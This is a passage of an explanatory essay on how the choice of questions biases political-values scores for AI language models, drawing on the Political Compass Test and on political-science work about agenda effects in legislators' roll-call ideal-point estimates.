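# How the choice of questions biases estimates of an AI model's values

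## What a values test asks and how answers become a score

A values test for an AI model has a set of questions about politics, morality or society and a rule for turning the model's answers into a score. Most of the models tested are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Models typically score as left of center on economics and libertarian on social questions. People care about these results because many users now get news summaries and policy explanations from these models, and a consistent slant could change what those users consider reasonable.

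The score depends on both the model and the questions someone chose to ask. Political scientists have argued over a version of this problem for decades, because they estimate legislators' positions from their votes, and a legislature votes only on what reaches the floor. An agenda effect is a shift in a respondent's estimated position that comes from a change in the questions, not in the respondent.

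### Values, opinions and positions

In this literature, an opinion is a view on one issue, such as whether the rich pay too much tax. Values are broader and apply across issues, such as how much weight to give individual freedom against authority. A political position is a place on a scale that sums up many opinions. Researchers often don't distinguish between the three, and this rarely matters for scoring because nobody observes any of them directly. Researchers have only a list of answers, from which they infer a disposition, a tendency to answer or act in a certain way across many situations.

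Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, wrote of values "manifested in" models rather than saying that models have them, to avoid suggesting a human-like mind. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute that a test tries to capture, such as a personality trait. When Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply the word to a model in *Large language model psychometrics*, they mean a systematic pattern of responses and make no claim about an inner state. Whether models have dispositions stable enough to be worth measuring is a separate dispute, and it doesn't affect how scores are calculated.

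Ye and colleagues also describe psychological tests as samples of behaviour, which carry the errors that come with any sampling. This description is useful for tests of AI models too. An item is one question, statement, vote or scenario that a respondent faces. An instrument is a fixed set of items with its answer options and scoring rule. The target population of questions is the full set of questions to which the researcher wants the score to apply. A large part of the problem is that hardly anyone writes down this full set for a phrase like "economic policy".

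### The Political Compass Test

The best-known instrument in this field is the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire available since 2001. It contains 62 propositions, each a single sentence such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" or "all authority should be questioned". Röttger and colleagues count 7 propositions about the respondent's country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, 5 about religion and 6 about sex. The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places the respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian, both from −10 to +10.

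Critics have long doubted the test's theoretical grounding, but Röttger and colleagues chose it as their case study because many papers use it and its multiple-choice format resembles that of most other values tests for models. The test is also easy to use across languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used official versions in 14 languages.

The website does not publish its scoring weights, so researchers have had to infer them. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the site and fitted a linear model to the coordinates it returned. On 50 sets held back for checking, the model's typical error was about 0.003 points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic axis and 43 others count towards the social axis. One proposition,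 about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, counts towards neither. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand on the website, and the coordinates did not change whichever answer they gave.

Only 14 propositions appear under the economy heading, so at least four of those that determine the economic score appear under other topics. On average, moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points for an economic item, but the social score by only 0.47 points for a social item.

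### From one proposition to a score

A researcher cannot simply give a language model the test's web page, so the researcher writes a prompt around each proposition, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Röttger and colleagues' template opens with a question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition"), gives the proposition and the four answer options, and sometimes ends with an instruction that the model must pick one.

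In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) required models to reply with a single digit, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". They presented each proposition in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different digits. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The researchers set it to 0.5 and ran the whole questionnaire four times.

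The digit by itself has no political meaning. Agreeing that free markets make free people points right, while agreeing that corporations need more regulation would point left. A scoring key therefore assigns each possible answer to each item its own contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "strongly disagree" on the tax proposition contributes −5 to the economic total and "disagree" contributes −3, and that a model picks the stronger answer in three runs and the milder one in the fourth. The item's average contribution is then (−5 −5 −5 −3) / 4 = −4.5. The researcher adds up these averages over all the items on an axis and converts the totals to the compass scale:

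- economic score = (sum over 18 items) / 8 + 0.38
- social score = (sum over 43 items) / 19.5 + 2.41

The tax item in the example would move the economic score by −4.5 / 8, or about −0.56 points.

In real results, a single item can make a large difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English and found economic scores from −6.28 (Qwen-2.5) to −4.87 (Mistral Large). GPT-4o scored −5.68, which corresponds to a total of about −48.5 before conversion. The scores span 1.41 points, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on one average economic item would move a model nearly four fifths of that distance. All five models are clearly on the left by this test, but their order is much more fragile because GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 lie within 0.07 points of each other.

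There are other ways to get a score from a prompt. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues read off the probability that each model assigned to the four options, instead of having it write an answer, and used these probabilities to compute the model's average score. This removes the random variation that comes from sampling a single answer. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, ran a whole questionnaire in one continuous conversation to examine how a model's answers to different questions relate to each other.

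A score also needs a zero point. Pew Research Center built a scale of party leaning for a public quiz, weighting each question by how strongly its answers were associated with party identification among American voters and setting zero at the average registered voter. On the Political Compass, "left of centre" means left of a point that the test's makers chose, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that this point matches the average view of any public.

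### Other kinds of instrument

The Political Compass is one of several political questionnaires that score answers with a ready-made key. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combined it with two others, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. The study gave each test to every model ten times, rescaled the results to a common range and averaged them.

Tests based on opinion surveys compare a model's answers with people's. The World Values Survey, for example, has interviewed people in dozens of countries since 1981. Libovický adapted 143 of its questions for language models, rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, and took the squared difference between the model's answer and a country's average answer on each question. The mean of these squared differences measures how far the model is from that country. On this measure, the American and British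 publics differ by 0.009 and the German and Iranian publics by 0.069. This method uses no scoring key to classify answers as left-wing, but the choice of questions still determines which subjects are compared.

Voting advice questionnaires come from websites that help citizens choose a party at election time. The user responds to a few dozen policy statements and the site compares the answers with the parties' positions, so a model that fills in the questionnaire can be compared with real parties. Researchers can also use recorded votes, asking a model how it would have voted on motions that legislators voted on. This allows them to compare the model with legislators, but the questions reflect whatever shaped the legislature's agenda.

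Moral dilemmas describe a situation instead of a policy and ask which action is right or preferable. ETHICS and MoralChoice are two collections of moral questions for language models. Libovický's overview of the field also lists work that uses short moral vignettes and work on the ethics of self-driving cars.

Open-ended prompts don't give the model a list of answers to choose from. Röttger and colleagues asked models to write texts such as a blog post giving their opinion on a Political Compass proposition. A second model, GPT-4, then sorted each text into "agree", "disagree" or "neither". *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, presents scenarios that unfold in stages, and judge models grade each reply on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative. It converts the grades to numbers from −10 to 10 before weighting them. In both tests, the judge's mistakes affect the score. Röttger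 and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on 200 texts and found one disagreement, though sorting a text by agreement is surely easier than grading it for egalitarianism.

### Three choices the test writer makes

Whoever writes a test decides which questions to ask, how to word them and which answers to permit. Researchers can vary each of these choices separately, and it helps to distinguish them because the biases they introduce have different remedies.

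The writer of a values test must decide how many items, if any, to include on a subject such as taxation. The Political Compass gives more than a quarter of its propositions to personal social values and fewer than a tenth to religion. Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision since 2001, so newer controversies are missing. The scoring key also affects how much each subject counts. An item with a weight of zero, such as the compass's proposition about monopolies, has no effect on the score, and an item with double weight is much like two items.

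A test item about taxation could say "the rich are too highly taxed" or "the rich should pay more tax". Both concern the same issue, so a respondent with a firm view should agree with one and disagree with the other. Framing is wording or context that changes how an issue appears without changing the issue itself. It affects people as well as models. In a thesis on voting advice questionnaires, Bruinsma found that wording items positively or negatively changed both the users' answers and the party that the site matched them with. With language models, the researcher also words the prompt around the item. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) lists openings that range from "What is your view on the following proposition" to "Give your verdict on the following proposition".

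The Political Compass is a forced-choice test, meaning that respondents must pick a listed option and cannot qualify their answer, abstain or answer freely. A respondent who thinks that it depends on the tax cannot say so. Pew Research Center's *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* (2014) reports that frustration with either-or answers was one of people's strongest reactions to its 23-question political quiz. Other tests are a little less restrictive. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used a set of German political theses with three official answers, while the compass has four. The answer format also includes the order of the options, and the same paper presented the compass's answers both agree-first and disagree-first.

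### Random error and bias

A score can be wrong in two different ways, as two respondents who ignore the propositions illustrate. One picks among the four compass answers at random, and the other always picks whichever option comes first.

Under the reconstructed weights of Debevc and colleagues, the random respondent lands at the origin on average. A single attempt will usually miss it, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, but the misses go in all directions and cancel as attempts accumulate. This is random error. The respondent that always picks the first option, when that option is "strongly disagree", scores about 0.0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis. It looks firmly authoritarian, and it will look exactly as authoritarian on the hundredth attempt. This is bias. Repetition does nothing about it, whereas reversing the order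 of the options in half the attempts does. (The example is also a warning about scores near zero, which can come from a moderate respondent or from one that is answering noise.)

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' data, the variance of GPT-4o's economic score in Spanish across four runs rounds to zero. The model answers those 18 items consistently, but a researcher can't infer from this how it would score on 18 other items.

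The same distinction applies to the choice of items, and here a little algebra helps. Suppose a researcher draws *n* items independently from some source, and the average answer in that source differs from the average in the target population of questions by an amount *b*. Write *σ²* for the variance of answers from item to item. The expected squared error of the test's average is then

*b²* + *σ²* / *n*

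Adding items shrinks the second term. It leaves the first alone, because the new items come from the same source as the old ones.

Suppose a model would agree with 70 per cent of all the statements a researcher wants to cover, but with 80 per cent of those in the collection the researcher draws from. With 62 items, the random error is typically around 5 percentage points, and the result might by luck be close to 70. With 620 items, the error falls to about 1.6 points, so the result will probably be close to 80, about ten points too high. This bias can arise without any political motive if the collection leans on old controversies or on topics that happened to be easy to phrase.

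The size of *b* is hard to estimate from the test itself. Levy Yeyati and colleagues drew new sets of items from the existing questionnaire 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, to check whether a few propositions accounted for the differences they had found between languages. They note that the resulting intervals do not measure ordinary sampling error, because the Political Compass is a fixed list, not a random sample from a larger population. A topic missing from the 62 propositions is also missing from every redrawn set.

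## How the choice of votes distorts estimates of legislators' positions

Party leaders, committees and individual members decide which proposals come to a vote, so a legislature's voting record is also not a random sample of proposals. Political scientists have worked out in some detail how this selection can distort estimates of members' positions, but they still disagree about how often it does.

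### Ideal points and cutpoints

Most of this work uses the spatial voting model. In its simplest form, the model places legislators and policies on a single line, here running from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A legislator's ideal point, *x*, is the position on the line that she prefers most. Each vote offers a choice between two positions: *y*, the policy that a yes vote supports, and *n*, the policy that a no vote supports, which is often the status quo. The legislator votes yes if the yes position is closer to her ideal point:

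|*x* − *y*| < |*x* − *n*|

Squaring both sides and cancelling *x*² gives 2*x*(*n* − *y*) < (*n* − *y*)(*n* + *y*). If the yes position lies to the right of the no position, *n* − *y* is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*x* > (*y* + *n*) / 2

The midpoint between the current policy and the proposed one is the cutpoint, where a legislator would be indifferent. If a bill would move tax policy from −0.2 to 0.4, its cutpoint is 0.1, so everyone to the right of 0.1 votes yes and everyone to the left votes no. Members at 0.15 and 0.9 both vote yes, so a researcher needs another vote with a cutpoint between their positions to tell them apart.

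Clinton (2012) points out in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* that a member's ideal point may reflect her own preferences, those of her constituents or some mixture. Party pressure makes ideal points harder to interpret. If leaders push a member at *x* by an amount *p*, her votes will fit a position of *x* + *p*, and a researcher who has only the votes can't tell how much of it is pressure.

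Real legislators also vote less tidily than the inequality implies. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a member compares her squared distances from the two policies and that random error, with standard deviation *σ*, disturbs the comparison. The probability of a yes vote is then

P(yes) = Φ(*βx* − *α*), where *β* = 2(*y* − *n*) / *σ* and *α* = (*y*² − *n*²) / *σ*

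Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This is an item response model, the same one that educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. *β* is the vote's discrimination, which grows as the two policies move further apart and shrinks as voting gets noisier. Dividing *α* by *β* gives (*y* + *n*) / 2, which is the cutpoint.

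If *σ* is 0.6 for the tax bill, then *β* = 2 and *α* = 0.2. A member at the cutpoint votes yes with probability 0.5, a member at 0.6 with probability 0.84, and a member at −0.4 with probability 0.16.

The researcher observes only the yes and no votes and has to estimate everything else. For the 105th US Senate, with 100 members and 534 votes that weren't unanimous, that means estimating 100 ideal points and two numbers per vote, or 1,168 unknowns. The line also has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to choose a scale, and every estimate is relative to that choice. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing two well-known senators at −1 and 1, or setting the members' average to zero and their standard deviation to one.

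The model fits the US Congress well. With a single dimension, it correctly classified 89.9 per cent of 444,326 individual decisions in the 106th House of Representatives. But a good fit to the votes that took place is weak evidence of how legislators would have voted on matters that never came to a vote.

### Artificial extremism

Interest groups in Washington use a much simpler method, in which a group picks perhaps twenty votes it cares about and reports how often each member voted its way. In *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992), James Snyder argued that these ratings make legislators look more extreme than they are, because the groups tend to leave out lopsided votes. A lopsided vote has its cutpoint towards an edge of the membership, whereas a close vote has it near the middle, so leaving out a lopsided vote removes one of the few that could separate a moderate from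 an extremist on the same side.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that legislators vote without error, and that each one's score is the percentage of 100 votes on which she takes the right-wing side. She takes that side whenever the cutpoint is to her left, so her score is the percentage of cutpoints to her left. If the cutpoints are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a legislator at position *x* scores 100 × (*x* + 1) / 2. A legislator at 0.1 scores 55 and one at 0.3 scores 65. If the cutpoints are instead spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2, a legislator within that range scores 100 × (*x* + 0.2) / 0.4. The legislator at 0.1 then scores 75, and the one at 0.3, who is to the right of every cutpoint, scores 100.

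| Where the 100 cutpoints lie | Legislator at −0.1 | Legislator at 0.1 | Legislator at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from −1 to 1 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Only between −0.2 and 0.2 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Only between 0 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Evenly from −1 to 1, but none between −0.2 and 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 56 |

The three legislators' positions are the same in every row. A reader who took the second row at face value would think the legislator whose position is 0.3 was at the far right of the chamber, level with a colleague at 0.9. Doubling the number of votes wouldn't help, because the new cutpoints would fall in the same narrow band.

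The third row has a different distortion, which makes everyone look more left-wing than they are. Both kinds matter when someone compares ratings from different years. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999) observe in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* that a rating's scale can shift and stretch because the set of rated votes keeps changing. A senator's rating can therefore fall from one year to the next even though her views haven't changed.

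*The R² = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) compares the ratings that a liberal group, Americans for Democratic Action, and the American Conservative Union gave legislators for 1971 to 1996. The two groups choose almost entirely different votes. In 1995, the conservative group used only one of the liberal group's 20 Senate votes. Their ratings still correlate at −0.93 in the Senate and −0.92 in the House, which looks like strong evidence that the choice of votes hardly matters.

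Despite the correlation, the two groups' ratings often disagree at the ends of the scale. The conservative group gave House members a zero 1,031 times, which should mark them as perfect liberals. The liberal group gave the same member a perfect 100 in only 18.5 per cent of those cases, and 90 or more in only 44 per cent. Brunell and colleagues attribute this to the groups' motives. Each group wants to tell its friends apart and is content to score all its opponents near zero. In the spatial model, the liberal group picks votes whose cutpoints lie among liberals, so conservatives all fall on the same side of them.

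The friends-and-enemies account is probably right about the liberal group and only partly right about the conservative one. The liberal group's House ratings vary less among Republicans (standard deviation 18.7) than among Democrats (28.1), as the account predicts. The conservative group's ratings vary slightly more among Democrats (24.2) than among Republicans (21.8), which is the opposite of what it predicts, although the Democrats' ratings do cluster near zero.

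The distortion also affects other research that uses these ratings. Brunell and colleagues used the liberal rating to predict how loyally House members vote with their party. When they used the conservative rating to correct for errors in the liberal one, the estimated effect of ideology rose by nearly 11 per cent. The error is modest, but anyone who relied on the liberal rating alone would have had no sign of it.

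### When agenda-setters choose the votes

Interest groups select from votes that have already taken place. Before that, the legislature chooses what to vote on, and its choice affects every method of scoring. Clinton used a simulation to find out how much this could distort the estimates. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true ideal points and can then compare the estimates with them.

He placed 51 legislators on the line from −1 to 1, with 22 spread evenly over the left half and 29 over the right half, in proportion to the parties in the US House of 2011–12. He then drew 1,000 status quo policies, spread evenly over the same line, and applied three rules for what happens to each:

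- Under the median rule, someone always proposes the policy that the median legislator likes best.
- Under positive agenda-setting, one legislator to the right of the median makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.
- Under negative agenda-setting, this legislator can only decide whether a policy comes up at all. If it does, the chamber moves it to the median's ideal point.

For comparison, he generated 1,000 votes whose cutpoints were spread evenly. He gave the legislators three levels of voting error, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01, and ran every combination 50 times.

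A hypothetical example shows why the rules matter. The median legislator is at 0.1, and an agenda-setter at 0.5 makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the status quo is 0.3, the setter wants to move it right and the median wants to move it left, so no proposal can succeed and no vote takes place. If the status quo is 0.7, the setter proposes 0.5 and the cutpoint is 0.6. If the status quo is −0.5, the setter also proposes 0.5, which the median accepts because it is closer to 0.1 than −0.5 is, and the cutpoint is 0. For any status quo between −0.3 and 0.1, the setter proposes the most right-wing policy the median will accept, and the cutpoint is at the median's position, 0.1.

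No status quo produces a cutpoint between 0.1 and 0.5, so members at 0.2 and 0.4 vote alike on everything if they vote without error, and no statistical method can separate them. Members to the left of −0.25 can't be separated from one another either, because even a status quo of −1 gives a cutpoint of only −0.25. Negative agenda-setting leaves the same gap in cutpoints between the median and the setter.

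Clinton found that the estimates correlated with the true positions at 0.96 or more in every case. The lowest correlation came from positive agenda-setting with the smallest voting error. In that case, the estimates for members between the median and the agenda-setter bunched together, as did those for the extremists at each end. With more error, the bunching in the middle faded, and at the highest level of error the estimates tracked the true positions closely under every rule.

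Estimates improve when members vote with more error, because members make more mistakes when they are close to a cutpoint, and the frequency of their mistakes therefore indicates how far they are from it. Suppose the setter in the example proposes to move policy from −0.1 to 0.3, which gives a cutpoint of 0.1. With an error of 0.01, members at 0.2 and 0.4 both vote yes practically every time. With an error of 0.1, the member at 0.2 votes yes 79 per cent of the time and the member at 0.4 does so 99 per cent of the time, a difference that a researcher can easily detect over a few hundred votes. If members voted with no error at all, a researcher could learn only their order, not the distances between them.

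A correlation of 0.96 is usually enough to tell whether a member sits on the left or the right of the chamber. But correlations are insensitive to bunching, and much research depends on the distances between members. At the middle level of error, the correlations exceeded 0.98, yet the estimated distance between the median and the agenda-setter was 0.64 with evenly spread cutpoints and 0.37 under negative agenda-setting. The selection of votes thus reduced the estimated distance by more than 40 per cent. Political scientists use this distance to predict how often a legislature will be deadlocked.

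### Votes that leave no record

Legislatures hold many votes without recording how each member voted. Members may call out "aye" or "no", raise their hands or stand up, and the chair announces the result. Researchers can estimate ideal points only from roll calls, in which the legislature publishes each member's vote. In *Off the Record*, Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2006) warned that theories of why legislators request roll calls imply that these votes are selected on the same characteristics that scholars use them to study.

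Several studies of roll-call votes in the European Parliament had concluded that party groups organise voting along ideological lines and that nationality matters much less. Carrubba et al. (2004) collected data on unrecorded votes and judged the evidence for this conclusion dubious.

Many legislatures have this problem. Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, read the rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 105 of the chambers, the standard way of voting on most business doesn't record how each legislator voted. Only 18 use roll calls for everything.

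The roll-call record can be far from complete even where members can easily request a roll call. Ainsley and colleagues examined 15 chambers for which they could find the total number of votes. Roll calls made up 12 per cent of votes on average, but less than 1 per cent in the five chambers where a single member can demand one.

How much this matters depends on why members ask for roll calls. Party leaders may want a public record so that they can punish rebels, as Carrubba, Gabel and Hug (2008) assume in their model in *Legislative Voting Behavior, Seen and Unseen*. If so, recording votes changes how members vote. A rare direct check comes from the Swiss lower house, where a researcher obtained individual votes that members had expected to stay unpublished. Ainsley and colleagues report that parties were noticeably less united on those votes than on the public ones.

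The choice of which votes to record can distort the estimates even if recording doesn't change how anyone votes. Ainsley and colleagues simulated chambers of 100 members in which everyone votes sincerely and any member can request a roll call for a small penalty. Members request one when it will show that their party is clearly more united than the other. A vote whose cutpoint lies midway between the parties splits both about equally, so neither party gains from a roll call and the vote goes unrecorded.

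These missing votes would have distinguished moderates from each other. In the simulated chambers, a large share of the moderates, sometimes a majority, received identical estimates. This bias is the reverse of the one Snyder described, in which an interest group drops lopsided votes, removing the outer cutpoints and spreading moderates' scores apart. When parties avoid embarrassing votes, they remove the central cutpoints, and moderates' scores bunch together. The last row of the table above shows a simple version of this, where legislators at −0.1 and 0.1 both score 50. A researcher who knows only that someone selected the votes therefore can't tell which way the scores are wrong.

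In the simulation, too, adding roll calls made the moderates no easier to separate when the share of recorded votes stayed at around 10 per cent. Raising the share did help, but even with 64 per cent of votes recorded, 10.3 per cent of members shared the median estimate, compared with 2.8 per cent when the researchers used every vote.

Leaving votes unrecorded can also hide an entire dimension of disagreement. Ainsley and colleagues simulated 25 chambers in which members differed on two dimensions and only about 11 per cent of votes were recorded as roll calls. A standard check for the number of dimensions missed the second one in 10 chambers when applied to the roll calls, but in only one when applied to all the votes. The roll calls still included motions on both dimensions, so a researcher who looked through the list of topics would have noticed nothing wrong.

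### Members who do not vote

The discussion so far has assumed that every legislator faces the same set of votes. But legislators can abstain, and those who do in effect choose which questions they answer. Standard methods treat missing votes as random, unrelated to the issue or to the member's position.

Clinton gives an extreme example of what happens when this is false. A legislator who attends only party-line votes will always appear to vote with the most extreme members of her party, so her estimate will be extreme too. By the earlier arithmetic, a member at 0.3 who attends only votes with cutpoints between −0.2 and 0.2 takes the right-wing side every time, while a colleague with identical views who attends every vote does so 65 per cent of the time.

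Members of the US Congress miss few votes, so missed votes probably affect the estimates of only a handful of them. They matter more in legislatures where members stay away to avoid taking a position. *No News Is News*, by Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl, accounts for this by modelling the decision to vote and the choice of side together. This requires a theory of why members abstain, and a wrong theory could make the estimates worse.

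The same problem arises when researchers use public statements in place of votes, for instance to put presidents on the same scale as members of Congress. A president speaks out on some bills and stays silent on many others, and the choice is probably not random.

### Consistency and extremity

Even a score based on a complete record can be misread. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) argues that scales built from many issues measure how consistently someone takes the liberal or conservative side, but that scholars misread them as measuring how extreme the person's views are.

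He compares a legislator and a voter who each answer yes-or-no questions on two issues. The legislator holds mildly conservative views on both, so he gives the conservative answer both times and gets the most conservative score possible. The voter holds a very liberal view on one issue and a very conservative view on the other, so her answers cancel out and she scores in the centre.

The mistake can make a legislator who represents her constituents well look extreme. In a district with five voters and five issues, each voter might be liberal on three issues and conservative on two, in different combinations, so that each issue has a liberal majority of three to two. A representative who voted with the majority on every issue would score 100 per cent liberal, while each of her constituents would score 60. To match their scores, she would have to vote against the majority on two issues, no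 matter which two.

This is a real problem only if ordinary people's views are mixed in this way and don't just look mixed because surveys are noisy. Defenders of scaling have argued that noise is the explanation. They say a person has a single underlying ideology but makes many mistakes in applying it, so answers on different issues correlate weakly.

Broockman tested this by asking 515 people the same questions about twelve issues on two occasions. If noise were the explanation, people's answers on the same issue would correlate about as weakly over time as their answers on two different issues. The average correlation was 0.56 for the same issue and 0.13 for different issues. This seems fairly strong evidence that people hold stable opinions on particular issues that their overall ideology doesn't predict.

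Broockman also offered respondents seven policies on each issue, ranging from well to the left of the Democratic party to well to the right of the Republicans. People with centrist scores on a standard scale were no more likely than others to choose moderate policies. On a typical issue, around 45 per cent of the public chose one of the four most extreme options. State legislators who answered the same questions chose these options slightly less often, although legislators look far more extreme than the public on the usual kind of scale. The legislators were a convenience sample, and Broockman thinks it is too early to overturn the conventional view based on this comparison.

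The test misrepresents the legislator and the voter in his example for different reasons. The mildly conservative legislator looks extreme because both questions have cutpoints near the centre, which is Snyder's artificial extremism again. A question about a far more radical conservative policy would have shown that she is a moderate. The voter's case is harder because she is far left on one issue and far right on another, and no single number can describe that accurately, whatever the cutpoints. Her score will depend on how many questions the test devotes to each issue.

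The objection is much weaker for legislators. In Broockman's survey, state legislators to the left of the Democratic party on one issue tended to be to its left on most others, and a single score summarised their views quite well. This helps to explain why scaling has been so successful in research on Congress and why critics have mainly objected to its use on voters.

### When the selection of votes matters

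Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a method that many scholars use to estimate ideal points from votes. In a 2007 book on the US Congress, which Ainsley and colleagues quote, they called the selection-bias story "logically correct but empirically irrelevant". They argued that the votes recorded in Congress are varied enough to reveal members' positions and the number of dimensions anyway.

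This reply is quite strong for Congress when the method estimates cutpoints. The House held 1,647 votes in 2009–10, including many lopsided ones, so there are likely to be cutpoints in most places where members need separating. An item response model also allows votes to differ in how informative they are about each member. Suppose all the cutpoints lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and each vote has a discrimination of 5. A member at 0.3 then takes the right-wing side about 90 per cent of the time, so her percentage rating would be about 90, when evenly spread votes would have given 65. A researcher who fits the model to the whole chamber can estimate that the cutpoints are close together, allow for it, and place the member closer to her true position.

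The reply doesn't cover ratings that only count votes, and it holds only if the cutpoints vary. Varying the topics isn't enough, since votes on farming, defence and abortion could all split a chamber at the same place. A doctoral thesis by Kisaalita (2020) supports a qualified version of the reply. Using a small subset of congressional votes didn't necessarily distort estimates of legislators' positions, but certain kinds of votes changed the estimates substantially.

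Even in Congress, the choice of votes sometimes affects estimates of members' positions. Clinton cites research showing that estimates for House members changed when the House began to allow recorded votes in the Committee of the Whole, where it debates amendments. The new rule had changed the mix of issues on which votes were recorded.

Another reply concerns voting error. Clinton argued in 2007 that some theories of lawmaking undermine their own tests, because they imply that the legislators whose support is decisive will all vote the same way on every bill that passes. A researcher who estimates positions from those bills should therefore find these legislators indistinguishable, whatever their true views. In *Theory Driven Bias in Ideal Point Estimates*, Hirsch (2010) simulated the theories with some random voting error. The problem appeared only when there were few votes and almost no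 voting error, and he concluded that it was unlikely to matter for data from Congress. Clinton's later simulation is consistent with Hirsch's result, since its highest level of error is the one Hirsch used.

The argument from error is weaker for many parliaments, where disciplined parties vote as blocs and members almost never deviate, so there are few mistakes from which to infer distances. Ainsley and colleagues note that such legislatures are common among those they studied. They also reran their simulation with voting error. Small and medium amounts of error didn't solve the problem with moderates. With large amounts, moderates no longer received identical estimates, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell them apart.

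The idea that error helps further assumes, as standard models do, that each mistake is an independent draw from the same distribution, for every member and every vote. If some members are more erratic than others, or if a whole group makes the same mistake on the same bill, the frequency of mistakes no longer measures distance in the way the model requires. Researchers also don't know how much error there is in a real legislature, so they can't check that there is enough.

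Votes in Congress fit a single left–right line remarkably well. One explanation is that committees and party leaders prevent votes on issues that would divide members along other lines. Snyder raised this possibility in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Voting* (1992). Rosenthal rejected it in the next article in the same journal issue, *The Unidimensional Congress Is Not the Result of Selective Gatekeeping* (1991, in its working-paper version). The question has stayed open. *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, which covers the House from 1875 to 1997, argues that control of the agenda can make a Congress with several lines of conflict appear to have only one.

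Rosenthal's answer matters most for whether one number can summarise a legislator. If he is right, members really line up in much the same order on most issues, and leaving an issue out will seldom change who is to the left of whom. The estimated distances between members could still be wrong, because Snyder's artificial extremism and the bunching in Clinton's simulation both arise even when every legislator and policy lies on a single line.

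Researchers can test for some of these effects directly by estimating each member's position separately from two sets of votes. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez, 2023) builds on models that test whether a legislator's ideal point differs between the two sets. To compare the estimates, researchers must put them on one scale, usually by assuming that some members or votes are the same in both sets. They also need recorded votes in both sets, so they can't test any issue that the leadership kept off the floor.

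## Whether the argument about votes applies to AI models

A values test for an AI model is open to the same criticism as a legislator's voting record if four premises hold:

1. Researchers use the score to draw conclusions about questions that aren't on the test.
2. The questions on the test aren't a representative sample of the target population of questions.
3. The model would answer the omitted questions differently, in a way that doesn't average out.
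4. The scoring rule doesn't correct for the difference.

All four have to hold for the choice of questions to bias the score. For example, an unbalanced questionnaire doesn't bias the score if the model would answer the omitted questions much as it answered the others.

### A test about health and policing

Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to 90 per cent of questions about health and 30 per cent of questions about policing. On a test with 30 health questions and 10 policing questions, it gives 27 + 3 = 30 left-wing answers out of 40, or 75 per cent. On a test with 10 health questions and 30 policing questions, it gives 9 + 9 = 18, or 45 per cent. A reader would call the model clearly left-wing after the first test and slightly right-wing after the second.

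If *w* is the share of items about health, the model's score is 30 + 60*w*. If health makes up a share *w*\* of the target population, the agenda effect is 60(*w* − *w*\*). If *w*\* is 40 per cent, the correct score is 54, so the score from the test with mostly health items is 21 points too high. The 60 in the formula is the gap between the model's answers on the two topics, and a model without a gap would get the same score from any mix of items.

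The mix affects comparisons too. The table adds a second model and an average voter, also invented, and gives the percentage of left-wing answers.

| Respondent | Health | Policing | Test with 30 health, 10 policing | Test with 10 health, 30 policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Average voter | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 |

Model A is to the left of Model B on one test and to its right on the other. Depending on the test, Model A is also either 20 points to the left of the average voter or at the same position. Giving everyone the same questions doesn't solve this problem unless the respondents differ by the same amount on every topic.

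Real models can have gaps like Model A's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare and a strongly conservative one on policing.

### What a score could estimate

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the researcher wants to know. There are at least three possibilities, each with its own population of questions.

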